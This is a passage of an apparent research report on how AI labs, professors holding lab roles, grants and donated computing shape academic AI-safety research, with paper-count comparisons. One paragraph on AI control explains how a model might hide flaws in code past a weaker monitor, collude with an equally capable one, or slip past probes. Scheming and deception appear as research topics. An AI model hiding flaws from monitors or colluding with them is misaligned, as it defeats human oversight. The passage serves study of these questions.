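The group's home page doesn't list its members, so their careers are hard to follow. Jacob Pfau was a PhD student there under Bowman and He He, a computer scientist at NYU. In 2022 he was trying to demonstrate ways that language models fail to generalize honestly, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau*. Feng, the postdoc Bowman and He He advised, became a professor. Yanda Chen, one of He He's PhD students, joined Anthropic after finishing in 2024, but Bowman didn't supervise him. These cases provide no evidence that Bowman's students tend to join his employer.

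In an FAQ on NYU's site, however, Bowman wrote that he could refer people to Anthropic only if he had worked with them directly for several months. This rule prevents him from recommending someone he barely knows, but it favours his own students and collaborators over equally good applicants from other universities. He also said he generally couldn't give candidates advice before their interviews.

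In the same FAQ, Bowman said he was not recruiting students for the academic years from 2023 to 2025 and suggested contacting others in the group. The group has continued without his full attention. In July 2026 Microsoft chose it for a new alliance of outside researchers who test AI systems for weaknesses, and gave it $25,000 to spend as it liked. When NYU (2026) announced the gift, it named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as the group's leaders. Bowman's inclusion conflicts with his own dates, and the university may have reused an old description.

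### Mentoring through MATS and lab fellowships

Fellows at MATS, a research training programme for people entering AI safety, each do a research project under a mentor, so they can work with these professors without joining their university groups. Grosse, Duvenaud and Bowman have all been mentors, but Duvenaud is the only one whose entry lists no role other than university professor.

Grosse's fellows work on the same subject he does at Anthropic. They try to improve influence functions and related methods, or use them to study problems such as emergent misalignment, the effect that Barak's applicants had to replicate. They also study out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions from facts it saw in training but not in the prompt.

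MATS's *Roger Grosse* offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week. Applicants need experience with the internals of language models, a strong background in statistics or applied mathematics, and the ability to work independently for weeks at a time. Grosse has projects ready to start but lets exceptional fellows pursue their own ideas. Another MATS listing for his projects gives Toronto as the location, so the programme may put some people in contact with his university group.

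Bowman mentors in MATS as part of Anthropic's team. His entry, *Sam Bowman*, lists subjects such as scheming, deception and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Duvenaud's entry, *David Duvenaud*, lists forecasting and the dynamics of society, and describes his main work as keeping states and institutions aligned with people after AGI. A fellow could therefore work with Duvenaud, a former Anthropic team leader, on a question that has little to do with the company's models.

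Labs can also provide mentors who are not professors. Akshay Jagadeesh, a neuroscientist with a PhD from Stanford who did a postdoc at Harvard, now works on safety at OpenAI and mentors on evaluations and alignment training, according to MATS's *Akshay Jagadeesh*. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship, in which people from outside the company spend several months doing safety research with its staff.

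Both kinds of programme make a professor's personal contacts less important, because people at universities with no link to a lab can apply. A fellow who spent several months with Bowman might meet his condition for a referral. But the programmes operate outside universities, so their mentoring isn't something professors brought back. The programmes could also weaken universities a little if promising students see a PhD as the slower way into safety research.

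### Advisory posts and board seats

After leaving Anthropic in October 2024, Duvenaud became an adviser to three AI safety organizations. He began advising Apollo Research in April 2025 and LawZero, a nonprofit computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer kinds of AI, that June. In January 2026 he became an adviser to AVERI, which promotes independent audits of frontier labs. He also served in 2025 on a group that advised the Canadian government on safe and secure AI.

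Duvenaud had previously advised mostly companies and investors, including Cohere, the AI company Element AI and the investment firm Radical Ventures, where he assessed start-ups. His work for Cohere and Radical ended when he joined Anthropic. His later shift to advising Apollo and AVERI fits the move toward safety that he had begun around 2017. His time at Anthropic probably helped him get these roles, because both organizations would value someone who had run a lab's evaluations.

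These posts could lead Toronto students to jobs outside the frontier labs. LawZero is a nonprofit, and AVERI aims to make the labs accountable to outsiders. So far, no student is documented as having taken this route.

Kolter is better placed to influence a lab but less able to place students there. O'Brien (2025) reported in an Associated Press profile that Kolter's four-member committee had the authority to halt a release. Kolter said the committee can request a delay until the company takes certain precautions. An agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general lets him attend every board meeting of the company's for-profit arm, although he is not on that board.

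Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He can therefore teach Carnegie Mellon students how such a committee works in general, but not how it decided a real case. Unlike Bowman at Anthropic, he also has no research team at OpenAI that needs staff.

Kolter's combination of posts creates possible conflicts of interest. When he joined OpenAI's board, he headed a department whose students might want jobs at the company and was chief technical adviser to the start-up Gray Swan AI. If OpenAI bought services from Gray Swan, or if one of his students applied to either company, he would have an interest on both sides. This does not mean that he has favoured anyone. Some of his connections to OpenAI are much older than his board seat, as he attended the company's launch party in 2015.

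### Paul Christiano's path

Christiano knew two of the seven professors, Aaronson and Madry, at MIT, and he joined OpenAI before either of them. Aaronson taught him when Christiano was an undergraduate there. In 2011, Christiano, Madry and three others published a prize-winning paper on a faster way to calculate the maximum flow through a network with limited capacity. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and left the year before Aaronson arrived.

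Christiano later moved outside the labs and founded ARC, which supplied two of the problems Aaronson's group has studied. He then went to the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he evaluated frontier models for the government. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the safety committee that Kolter chairs. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company.

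Aaronson's student went to the lab before Aaronson did, and the student's ideas later influenced Aaronson's research. In a placement pipeline, the professor would have gone first. Their connection began in an MIT classroom years before OpenAI existed, though their work histories alone might suggest that it came from Aaronson's lab role.

Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI after his appointment, but he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, since he would otherwise be helping to test the products of a company he oversees, but it also means CAISI can no longer use one of its most experienced people for evaluations.

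### Opportunities and narrower choices for students

A lab gives students opportunities that few universities can match. Bae could study Anthropic's own models, and Jain now leads a team that trains models before OpenAI releases them. Labs can also pay far more than universities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering about $550,000 to a new head of preparedness, the job Madry once held. That is a senior post, so the salary is a poor guide to what a new graduate would earn, but it suggests how much a lab will pay for experience in safety.

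A student who needs a supervisor's recommendation to join a lab has a reason to choose topics that interest the lab and to avoid criticizing it. This pressure is stronger if the supervisor works there, because the same person may judge the thesis and influence the hiring. A department could reduce it by giving such students a second supervisor with no lab role, as NYU in effect did for Pfau through its arrangement with He He.

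Students may also lose out if a professor's lab job leaves less time for teaching and supervision. Bowman told applicants that he wasn't taking new students. On his MIT page, Madry says he is on leave at OpenAI but also invites people who want to work with him to apply for a PhD, so applicants may not know how much supervision to expect.

Almost all the recent national growth in AI PhDs has gone to academia, which gives little support to the fear that labs are emptying universities of young researchers. The national figures don't show whether the same is true of safety research, where a few labs control the largest models and may attract a bigger share of graduates.

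Not every student who follows a safety professor into a lab works on safety. Salman describes his job at OpenAI as advancing the frontier of large language models, while Jain's is to make the models safer. If Madry's role helped both of them get hired, it contributed to OpenAI's capabilities work as well as its safety work.

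## Other routes by which labs and funders shape academic safety research

Labs publish lists of open problems, pay for research and give researchers free computing, so professors can find out what labs want studied without having worked at one or having former students there. Philanthropic and government funders also support safety research, sometimes together with the labs. A course or research topic that a professor seems to have brought back from a lab could instead have come through any of these routes.

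### Published problem lists

Members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which includes Grosse, often met researchers who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks but didn't know what work AI developers would find useful. In response, the team wrote *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which Anthropic published on January 10, 2025. Team members described problems they thought important and then sorted them into areas.

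| Area | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluating capabilities | Tests that track real-world effects, such as whether a system can do new research |
| Evaluating alignment | Ways to judge how a model would behave in high-stakes situations that nobody can anticipate |
| Understanding model cognition | Why a model gave an answer, how its persona affects its behaviour, and whether its written reasoning is its real reasoning |
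| AI control | Monitoring of a model's outputs and internal activity, and detection of unusual behaviour |
| Scalable oversight | Training on flawed human judgments, using AI to help supervise AI, and detecting dishonest answers |
| Adversarial robustness | Measures of the real harm that jailbreaks make possible, and defences that adapt to attackers |
| Other | Making models forget dangerous knowledge, and rules for groups of AI systems that interact |

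A university group could study many of these problems on a small public model. In AI control, for example, researchers assume that a model may be trying to cause harm and study whether safeguards would stop it. One safeguard is a second AI system that monitors everything the first one writes. A much weaker monitor may miss flaws that the first model has hidden in its code, while an equally capable one might collude with it. Another safeguard is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity while it writes secure and insecure code. A model has less control over its internal activity than over its output, so a probe might catch code that would fool a reader. But researchers usually have to train probes on artificial examples, and a probe that works on those may fail when a model misbehaves on its own.

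Anthropic called the list a "tasting menu" and said it was not a list of work the company was doing or supporting. The team wanted to see many of the problems solved but had no capacity to take them on. The list came with no money, so it probably had less influence than a grant would, though a student hoping for a job at Anthropic had an obvious reason to read it.

None of the list's headings covers watermarking, training data attribution or how institutions might change after AGI. Aaronson, Grosse and Duvenaud were working on these subjects before the list came out, so it can't explain their choices. The list overlaps much more with Barak's fall 2025 course, which covered interpretability, jailbreaks and scheming.

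If the list caused a topic to spread, the topic should have become more common after January 2025 at universities both with and without a returning professor, and some of the resulting papers should cite the list. A topic that a professor brought back should appear first at that professor's university, during or soon after the lab role. Dates alone can mislead. Barak's students experimented with a "good persona" eight months after Anthropic asked for research on personas, but their experiment grew out of work on emergent misalignment that Betley and his colleagues published in between. The list also draws on earlier university research, including a 2023 paper, co-written by Max Tegmark of MIT, on how language models represent truth. So a match between the list and a professor's work may mean that the lab took the idea from a university.

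### Grants from labs

OpenAI offered money along with its list of problems. *Superalignment Fast Grants* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) announced a grant programme on December 14, 2023, with a deadline two months later. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put up $10 million for research on keeping superhuman AI systems safe. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could get between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, because OpenAI particularly wanted to bring new people into the field.

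OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization first among its preferred topics. People will be weak supervisors of a superhuman system. Researchers can't yet test this directly, so they use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2. GPT-4 could either copy GPT-2's mistakes or learn the intended task and outperform it. OpenAI also named interpretability and scalable oversight, followed by a longer list that included honesty and adversarial robustness. Anthropic's list 13 months later included nearly all of these topics.

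OpenAI also offered grantees contact with its staff. It promised to invite them to a Slack workspace with its researchers and planned to hold office hours, so a grantee with no former colleague at OpenAI could get some of the contact that Grosse's students had by working at Anthropic. In return, OpenAI asked grantees for a short email every quarter and required them to make their results public.

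Three universities announced grants from OpenAI for this kind of research:

- Yu Meng received $200,000 to study how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistent human supervision, and how training data from AI compares with data from people. The University of Virginia, where he is an assistant professor, reported that OpenAI had funded only 50 of 2,700 proposals.
- Philip Torr's group won a grant for mechanistic interpretability, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). It pays for the research of a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, whose own agenda formed the core of the proposal.
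- Chien-Ju Ho received $133,000 to find out when weak human supervision can improve a strong model, as described in Washington University in St. Louis' *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models*. He compares it to chess, where a beginner may learn more from a slightly better player than from a world champion. His topic is almost exactly OpenAI's first one, though his university does not name the programme that paid for it.

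None of the three announcements mentions a lab role for the recipients, so OpenAI's topics could reach a university through a grant alone. But the grants were not entirely separate from the professors' lab roles, since OpenAI credited Madry among the contributors on the programme's announcement. While on leave from MIT, he may have influenced research in Virginia or Oxford more than at his own university.

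The grants outlasted the team they were meant to support. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Oxford announced its grant six months later. It is unclear whether OpenAI held a second round of grants. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* lists two more safety teams that the company has since closed, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. If recipients keep working on weak supervision after OpenAI has moved its money and attention elsewhere, the grants will have changed their research more deeply than a contract for a single project would have.

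The best evidence of what the grants changed would come from the 2,650 or so rejected proposals. OpenAI's grants moved academic research toward its priorities if applicants who narrowly missed out went back to other subjects, but made little difference to the choice of topic if those applicants did the same research anyway. Only OpenAI has the scores needed for this comparison. Without those scores, the next best evidence is what each recipient published before December 2023. A returning professor's influence should be concentrated among that professor's students and collaborators, rather than spread across 50 unrelated projects.

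Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pooled money with philanthropic partners to set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund's purposes include supporting independent, standardized evaluations of models. Duvenaud was running evaluations inside Anthropic at the time, so a new evaluation project at a university could be partly a result of the fund or of experience like his. OpenAI's largest academic programme is broader. OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research* describes a consortium of 15 founding partners, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford, that shares $50 million in grants, computing and model access for research of all kinds.

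### Donated computing and model access

Wang's safety course at UC San Diego had free use of Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines for fine-tuning language models. The company's standard teaching grant is $250 in credits per student (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker*), which would come to $15,000 for a class of 60. UC San Diego credits the company with helping to make the homework, classroom demonstrations and student projects possible. Homework and the project made up 65 percent of the grade. According to the course page, "Sponsor recognition does not influence grading, content, or academic policies."

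The syllabus supports that statement. Its longest topic was watermarking. Wang has published research on it, and a company that sells fine-tuning has no obvious interest in it. Students also studied privacy, copyright and attacks on image classifiers. A free tool can still affect a course without anyone intending it, because students tend to choose projects that the tool makes easy. Many departments could afford the cost themselves, though, and Barak reimbursed his students' computing costs.

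The San Diego course also weakens one of the better examples of something brought back from a lab, Barak's session on model specifications at Harvard. In the same term, a student in the second week of the San Diego course presented on "the GPT 'Spec'", apparently OpenAI's Model Spec. One student presentation is much less than a session in which the whole class writes specifications, but it shows that the subject could reach a classroom through a public document, without an instructor from OpenAI.

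Most of the early Tinker grants had nothing to do with safety. Recipients included a Stanford class on personalized language models, a Carnegie Mellon class on reinforcement learning and a chemistry lab. Duke University's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* describes another grant, for a course on language processing.

A newer programme is closer to OpenAI's approach of offering money with a list of research problems. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The company, which had just released two such models, asked for safeguards that survive further training by someone who wants to remove them, and for estimates of the worst harm a model could do after release. One proposed experiment is to fine-tune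 a model on defensive computer security skills, such as finding and repairing weaknesses, and measure how much the same training helps attackers.

The company also suggested studying the wider effects of narrow fine-tuning, such as emergent misalignment, and building filters for hazardous training data, for which it cited Ilyas and Engstrom's work on attribution. Applicants may also propose other topics.

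One could test whether donated computing changed a course by comparing its syllabus and projects before and after the credits arrived, and then with those of a similar course that had no sponsor. The kind of access donated also affects what researchers can study. In October 2026 Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 partners in a programme that gives scientists free use of Claude. Such credits let people use a finished model, but not search its training data, as Grosse's influence function study required, or analyze other users' conversations, as Sharma's study of disempowerment required.

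### Funders that are not labs

Coefficient Giving funds both research close to the labs' own topics and work well outside them. According to Granted AI, a grant search site, it expects to spend about $40 million through a call for technical research on alignment, interpretability and control, all of which are on Anthropic's list, though that figure may be out of date. Two other calls cover subjects that are not on Anthropic's technical list. The governance call, listed in *Request for Proposals*, typically offers $200,000 to $2 million a year for work on policy, law and international coordination. The other, from June 2026, invited proposals on how advanced AI could affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, and Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10 million to $30 million on it, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

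Coefficient Giving's biggest technical safety grant went to a nonprofit rather than a university. In July 2026, Pirate Wires (2026) reported a $160 million commitment to Resolution, which was founded the month before. Resolution will get $108 million as a base, and another $52 million if its hiring succeeds and it needs the computing. It wants to put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the frontier labs, and will pass a small part of the money on to other groups. The grant is 16 times the size of OpenAI's Fast Grants programme, and Resolution may recruit some of the people universities would like to keep. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving also encourages staff at frontier labs to leave and start their own projects. Experience from the labs may therefore reach nonprofits faster than it reaches universities.

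Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organization, chooses topics closer to the labs' own. Its 2026 interpretability call offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*. Ohio State researchers have won $500,000 from the same funder for AI safety and another $92,364 for work on keeping language models safe while in use. Schmidt's money also funded OpenAI's Fast Grants, so some overlap in topics is unsurprising.

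The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the government put the total at £27 million, of which OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, or about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the institute chose, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The first round accepted 60 of more than 800 applications. The institute had planned a second round for summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year.

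The UK AI Security Institute's aims are similar to the labs', but it seeks help from more disciplines. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT on the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, so that developers can better predict what kind of model they will get. The institute's *Our priority research areas* suggests that applicants looking for more ideas read the lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A lab's priorities could reach a university this way even though a government chose the project.

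A funder can also help students change direction. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended a grant of $500,000 over four years to Princeton for course development, teaching and research by two of Hazan's graduate students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen. The grant was meant to help them explore moving from optimization algorithms to alignment. Industry ties may also have played a part, since Hazan co-founded and directed Google AI Princeton, a company research lab, while he was a professor. Coefficient Giving also funds Aaronson's group in Austin and has offered to help other universities copy Barak's course, so it may have shaped academic safety work even where a professor did have a lab role.

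One could separate a funder's influence from a professor's by checking whether the topic appeared in the call for proposals before it appeared in the professor's work, and whether the funder's other grantees took it up. The first check suggests that Aaronson's topic was his own, since he was considering complexity questions about AI in 2022, three years before his grant.

The test fails for Grosse's current project. Schmidt Sciences is funding him to find or bound the probability that a model will do something rare and dangerous, such as carrying out a harmful plan, and to study the effects of training stages. Developers would need such estimates to make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe. Grosse was already on Anthropic's staff when he became a fellow in 2024, and Schmidt Sciences lists both Toronto and Anthropic as his institutions. If the project leads to work with Toronto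 students, the research question could have come from Anthropic and the funding from the fellowship. Only Grosse's own account of where the question came from could separate the company's influence from the funder's.

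## Whether academic research came to mirror lab priorities

Academic safety research could resemble the labs' research because the labs influenced it (mirroring) or because both responded to the same events (convergence). Universities can also influence labs, when company researchers adopt an academic idea.

Each explanation implies a different order of events. If a professor brought a lab's priorities back, the topic should appear first at that professor's university, after the lab role began. If researchers converged on the topic independently, it should appear in many places at about the same time. If the idea started at a university, the university's papers should come before the lab's.

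Labs and universities mainly converged on watermarking, since the Maryland group published its own scheme two months after Aaronson's lecture. Most of the method for influence functions went from Toronto to Anthropic. Barak's session on model specifications comes closest to mirroring lab priorities, because he drew on what he knew from OpenAI. A count of the topics that labs and universities share would include all three.

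### The argument in four claims

Anyone who thinks that lab roles made academic research mirror the labs has to defend four claims:

1. Professors with lab roles moved toward their lab's topics.
2. They would not have done so without the role.
3. The topics spread beyond their own students and collaborators.
4. The new work displaced other research.

If professors changed topics because of a lab but nobody followed them, only a few research groups changed. If others followed but displaced no other research, universities did more safety research overall, which most people worried about AI would welcome.

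### How the professors' research changed

Only four of the seven professors provide much evidence about whether their research topics changed. Bowman and Madry are still away from their universities, and Kolter's team had published its best-known attack on language models before he joined OpenAI's board.

Grosse and Barak best fit the argument that academic research came to mirror lab priorities. Grosse works on training data attribution at both Toronto and Anthropic, and much of Barak's course covered subjects that also appear on the labs' lists of research problems. Both still work for a lab. Aaronson and Duvenaud have left theirs, and their current research is further from what those labs do. Aaronson's group has worked on questions from ARC, and Duvenaud now studies institutions after AGI.

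If the same pattern appeared in a larger group, it might mean that a lab job keeps a professor close to the lab's topics and that the effect fades when the job ends. But professors whose interests match the lab's also have less reason to leave. Four people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

A lab's topics are also hard to define. Anthropic's problem list has no heading for training data attribution, although the company employs Grosse to work on it. If everything a lab pays for counted as a lab topic, a professor who took an existing subject into a lab, as Grosse did, would appear to have followed the lab.

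The claim that these professors would not have moved otherwise is weaker still. Grosse and Duvenaud had decided to work on safety before Anthropic existed, and Barak was lecturing on it in 2023. A general interest in safety doesn't explain why someone picks a particular topic, so the mirroring argument is still plausible for the session on specifications and for the Toronto group's interest in separate stages of training. It doesn't work for most other topics, because professors with no known lab role took them up too. Henderson's Princeton students were debating papers on jailbreaks and interpretability a term before Barak's course began.

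### Comparing lab papers with university papers

To find out whether lab topics spread more widely, researchers have to count papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. The team searched a public database for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose titles or abstracts mentioned terms such as "language model", and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They collected 9,439 papers and used keywords, then one of OpenAI's models, to classify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

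The table counts papers by share of authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors gets credit for half a paper.

| Measure | Six universities | Five companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 |
| Average citations per generative AI paper | 22 | 78 |
| Papers on misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Papers on medical uses | 53 | 9 |
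| Papers on factual accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 |
| Papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. According to Strauss and colleagues, only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. Relative to total output, universities published nearly three times as many papers on misinformation as the companies did, while the companies published twice as many on factual accuracy.

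These differences are evidence against the idea that universities simply copied the labs' priorities. The evidence is limited because the counts for particular risks come from keyword searches and some are very small. The totals also cover more than five years, so universities could have moved toward those priorities during that time while still differing from the labs.

Universities and companies both published little research on AI systems in everyday use. Only 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies' covered risks such as misinformation or high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance. Universities may have neglected this work more because they lacked access to data than because they were imitating the labs. Companies hold the records of how people use their products and rarely share them, so academics who want to study a chatbot often have to test it in artificial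 conditions, as labs do before release.

The citation figures suggest how lab topics could spread without help from professors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations in safety research than any of the six universities. After adjusting for topic, the odds that a company paper was among the most cited 1 percent were about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

However, a citation doesn't prove imitation, because a researcher may cite a lab's paper after using the lab's model or because they disagree with the paper's conclusion. The citation data also omit roughly 13,000 citations of the 2022 OpenAI paper on following instructions, which is on the Harvard reading list and both Princeton lists. Including those citations would increase the labs' lead.

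Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, so joint papers are unlikely to be the main route of influence. They noted that academics constantly move to labs and back, but their method can't measure what those people do. They assigned each author a single institution, choosing one of the eleven in their sample where possible. Toronto, Harvard and UT Austin are not among the eleven, so an author who listed both Toronto and Anthropic, as Grosse has done, would count only toward Anthropic.

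This way of counting can even hide professors' influence on labs. Strauss and colleagues mention Anthropic's research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, as an exception to the labs' neglect of how models behave in everyday use. Duvenaud and Bowman, who were professors, both co-wrote two of the papers that Strauss and colleagues cite for this, but the research appears as Anthropic's.

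They attribute the labs' focus on alignment partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that emphasizes unlikely but catastrophic risks. They say this philosophy spread from companies to academia, but they credit Russell at Berkeley and Nick Bostrom at Oxford with connecting it to technical research, which would mean that part of the agenda universities seemed to copy from the labs came from universities.

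### The growth of safety research since 2023

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, covers more papers and a later period. A language model classified the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers in two stages. The papers came from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on the ethics of AI.

Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Its share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. The count combines papers from labs and universities, but the growth is far too large to attribute to seven professors and their students.

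The timing also rules out some other causes. Anthropic published its problem list in January 2025, after safety papers had more than tripled in a single year. Applications for OpenAI's Fast Grants closed in February 2024, too late to have influenced most of that year's papers. The timing of the increase fits much better with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Meta's first Llama models a few months later, which gave universities something to experiment on.

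Academics followed the labs in the broad sense that they studied models companies had built, just as researchers who study social media follow the companies that run it. But they could study a company's product without sharing its research priorities. The papers would show that academics shared those priorities only if they concentrated on the problems the labs considered most important.

Academic research came to mirror lab priorities only in part. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72 percent of the safety papers, and all three are important at the labs. But AI control, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for only 28 of 2,182 papers. Only two are mainly about control, although it has its own section on Anthropic's list.

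Researchers can do interpretability research on a small model that anyone can download, but realistic tests of dangerous capabilities usually need the strongest models. Academics may therefore have chosen the lab topics they could study with the models available to them. The count probably also understates work on newer subjects, because it includes only papers from the ten conferences, and much research on control and scheming appears elsewhere.

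A bigger problem with the count is its definition of safety. Silva and Oduro deliberately took the definition from the labs' own frameworks and based their categories partly on Anthropic's list, which makes sense because they wanted to find out what the labs' definition leaves out. But a paper had to roughly fit that definition to be included, so the included papers were bound to look like lab research.

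*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which uses a different definition of AI safety, maps the terms that appear together in peer-reviewed papers on the subject. The largest group of terms concerns trust, accountability and assurance that a system is safe. Others concern reinforcement learning for control systems and cybersecurity. This research has more in common with safety engineering in aviation or medicine than with the labs' lists.

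The classification is reasonably reliable for broad trends. When Silva and Oduro repeated it on a sample with a second language model, the two models agreed 98 percent of the time on which papers to keep for closer reading, and 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper. Much of that 85 percent agreement could have come from chance, since most of the papers were judged to have such an aim. The steep rise in safety papers would still be evident even with many errors of this kind, but the results for small categories might not hold.

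### Whether safety research displaced other work

AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, grew even though it was the field most likely to lose ground. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, and the ethics share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent. Ethics and safety together rose from about 5 percent of papers to about 12 percent, while the share from the rest of machine learning fell.

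Some of that change may have been relabelling rather than a loss of safety research. Researchers who studied the robustness of image classifiers could have moved to studying jailbreaks in language models, and the study would have counted them as safety researchers only after the move.

At the larger conferences, which cover machine learning and language processing, the ethics share fell to 4.2 percent in 2025, while the safety share reached 6.4 percent. The overall ethics total doesn't reflect this decline. Ethics might also have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many students and so much money. Paper counts can't show whether it would have, because nobody knows what those students would have studied instead.

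Silva and Oduro are most concerned about research on harm to Black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Several papers found that toxic-language filters, which were meant to make models safer, harmed speakers of African American English, but these papers presented the harm as a problem of ethics. This supports the claim that safety researchers have a narrow idea of harm. It doesn't show displacement, since papers focused on race increased from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, at about the same rate as ethics papers generally.

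Concern about companies narrowing the field predates the current interest in safety. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used a topic model, which infers subjects from words that occur together, to analyze AI papers in a large preprint archive. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research and more influential. Company researchers specialized in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and did less work on ethics, social effects and health.

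A field can narrow even if no company tries to steer it. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining an alternative. Society benefits from having the alternative in case the dominant technology falls short, but the researcher who maintains it gets little of that benefit, so most researchers work on the dominant technology. Chance can decide which technology becomes dominant. Deep learning, for example, took off partly because computer chips designed for video games happened to suit it.

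The same thing could happen within safety research. If most reviewers, funders and employers understand interpretability, a student who chooses it takes less risk than one who works on an unfamiliar theory. Silva and Oduro found only 37 papers in six years on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, which took up much of the first half of Grosse's course. The field has never had many researchers, and their work often appears outside conferences, so the small number doesn't prove that lab topics displaced it.

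The older research also complicates the complaint that academic research mirrors lab priorities, because the concern in 2020 was that companies neglected the risks of their technology. Several companies now have large safety teams, so a university that copies them may do more research on risk than it otherwise would. Critics would then have to argue that the labs chose the wrong risks or that academics accept the labs' results too readily.

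### What would isolate the professors' influence

None of these studies isolates the effect of professors with lab roles. To do that, a researcher would have to match each professor with similar ones who stayed at their universities, and compare how the two groups' topics changed. Suppose lab topics rise from 10 to 40 percent of a professor's papers after the role begins, but from 10 to 30 percent among the matched professors. The role would then account for about 10 points of the 30-point rise, and wider changes in the field for the other 20.

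The comparison would mislead if the lab had chosen a professor who was already changing direction, as Duvenaud was. The researcher would need several years of papers from before the role to check that the two groups' research had been changing at the same rate. Papers by students and nearby colleagues would show whether the change spread to them.

Collecting the data would be slow, but others have done something similar. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of large technology companies in language research, annotators recorded when someone worked at both a university and a company. Such people are uncommon. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports an earlier analysis of 22 million scientific articles in which fewer than 5 percent of authors with several affiliations were affiliated with both a university and a company.

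Seven safety professors would be too small a sample. A researcher could add the computer scientists who split their time between universities and companies before 2022, though most did not work on safety.

### The dispute over dual affiliation

Computer scientists were already arguing about dual affiliation in 2018, when Facebook was expanding its AI laboratory with professors who kept their university jobs. Ben Recht of Berkeley, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros argued in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", that the practice harms students and holds back research and innovation, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018).

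Part of the disagreement was about how professors should divide their time. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at NYU, spent 80 percent of his time at the company. He told reporters that his researchers usually gave the company 20, 50 or 80 percent of their time, and he denied that this was poaching (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2018). Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed an even split. Aaronson's plan to keep 30 percent of his time for Texas was closer to LeCun's arrangement than to Etzioni's proposal.

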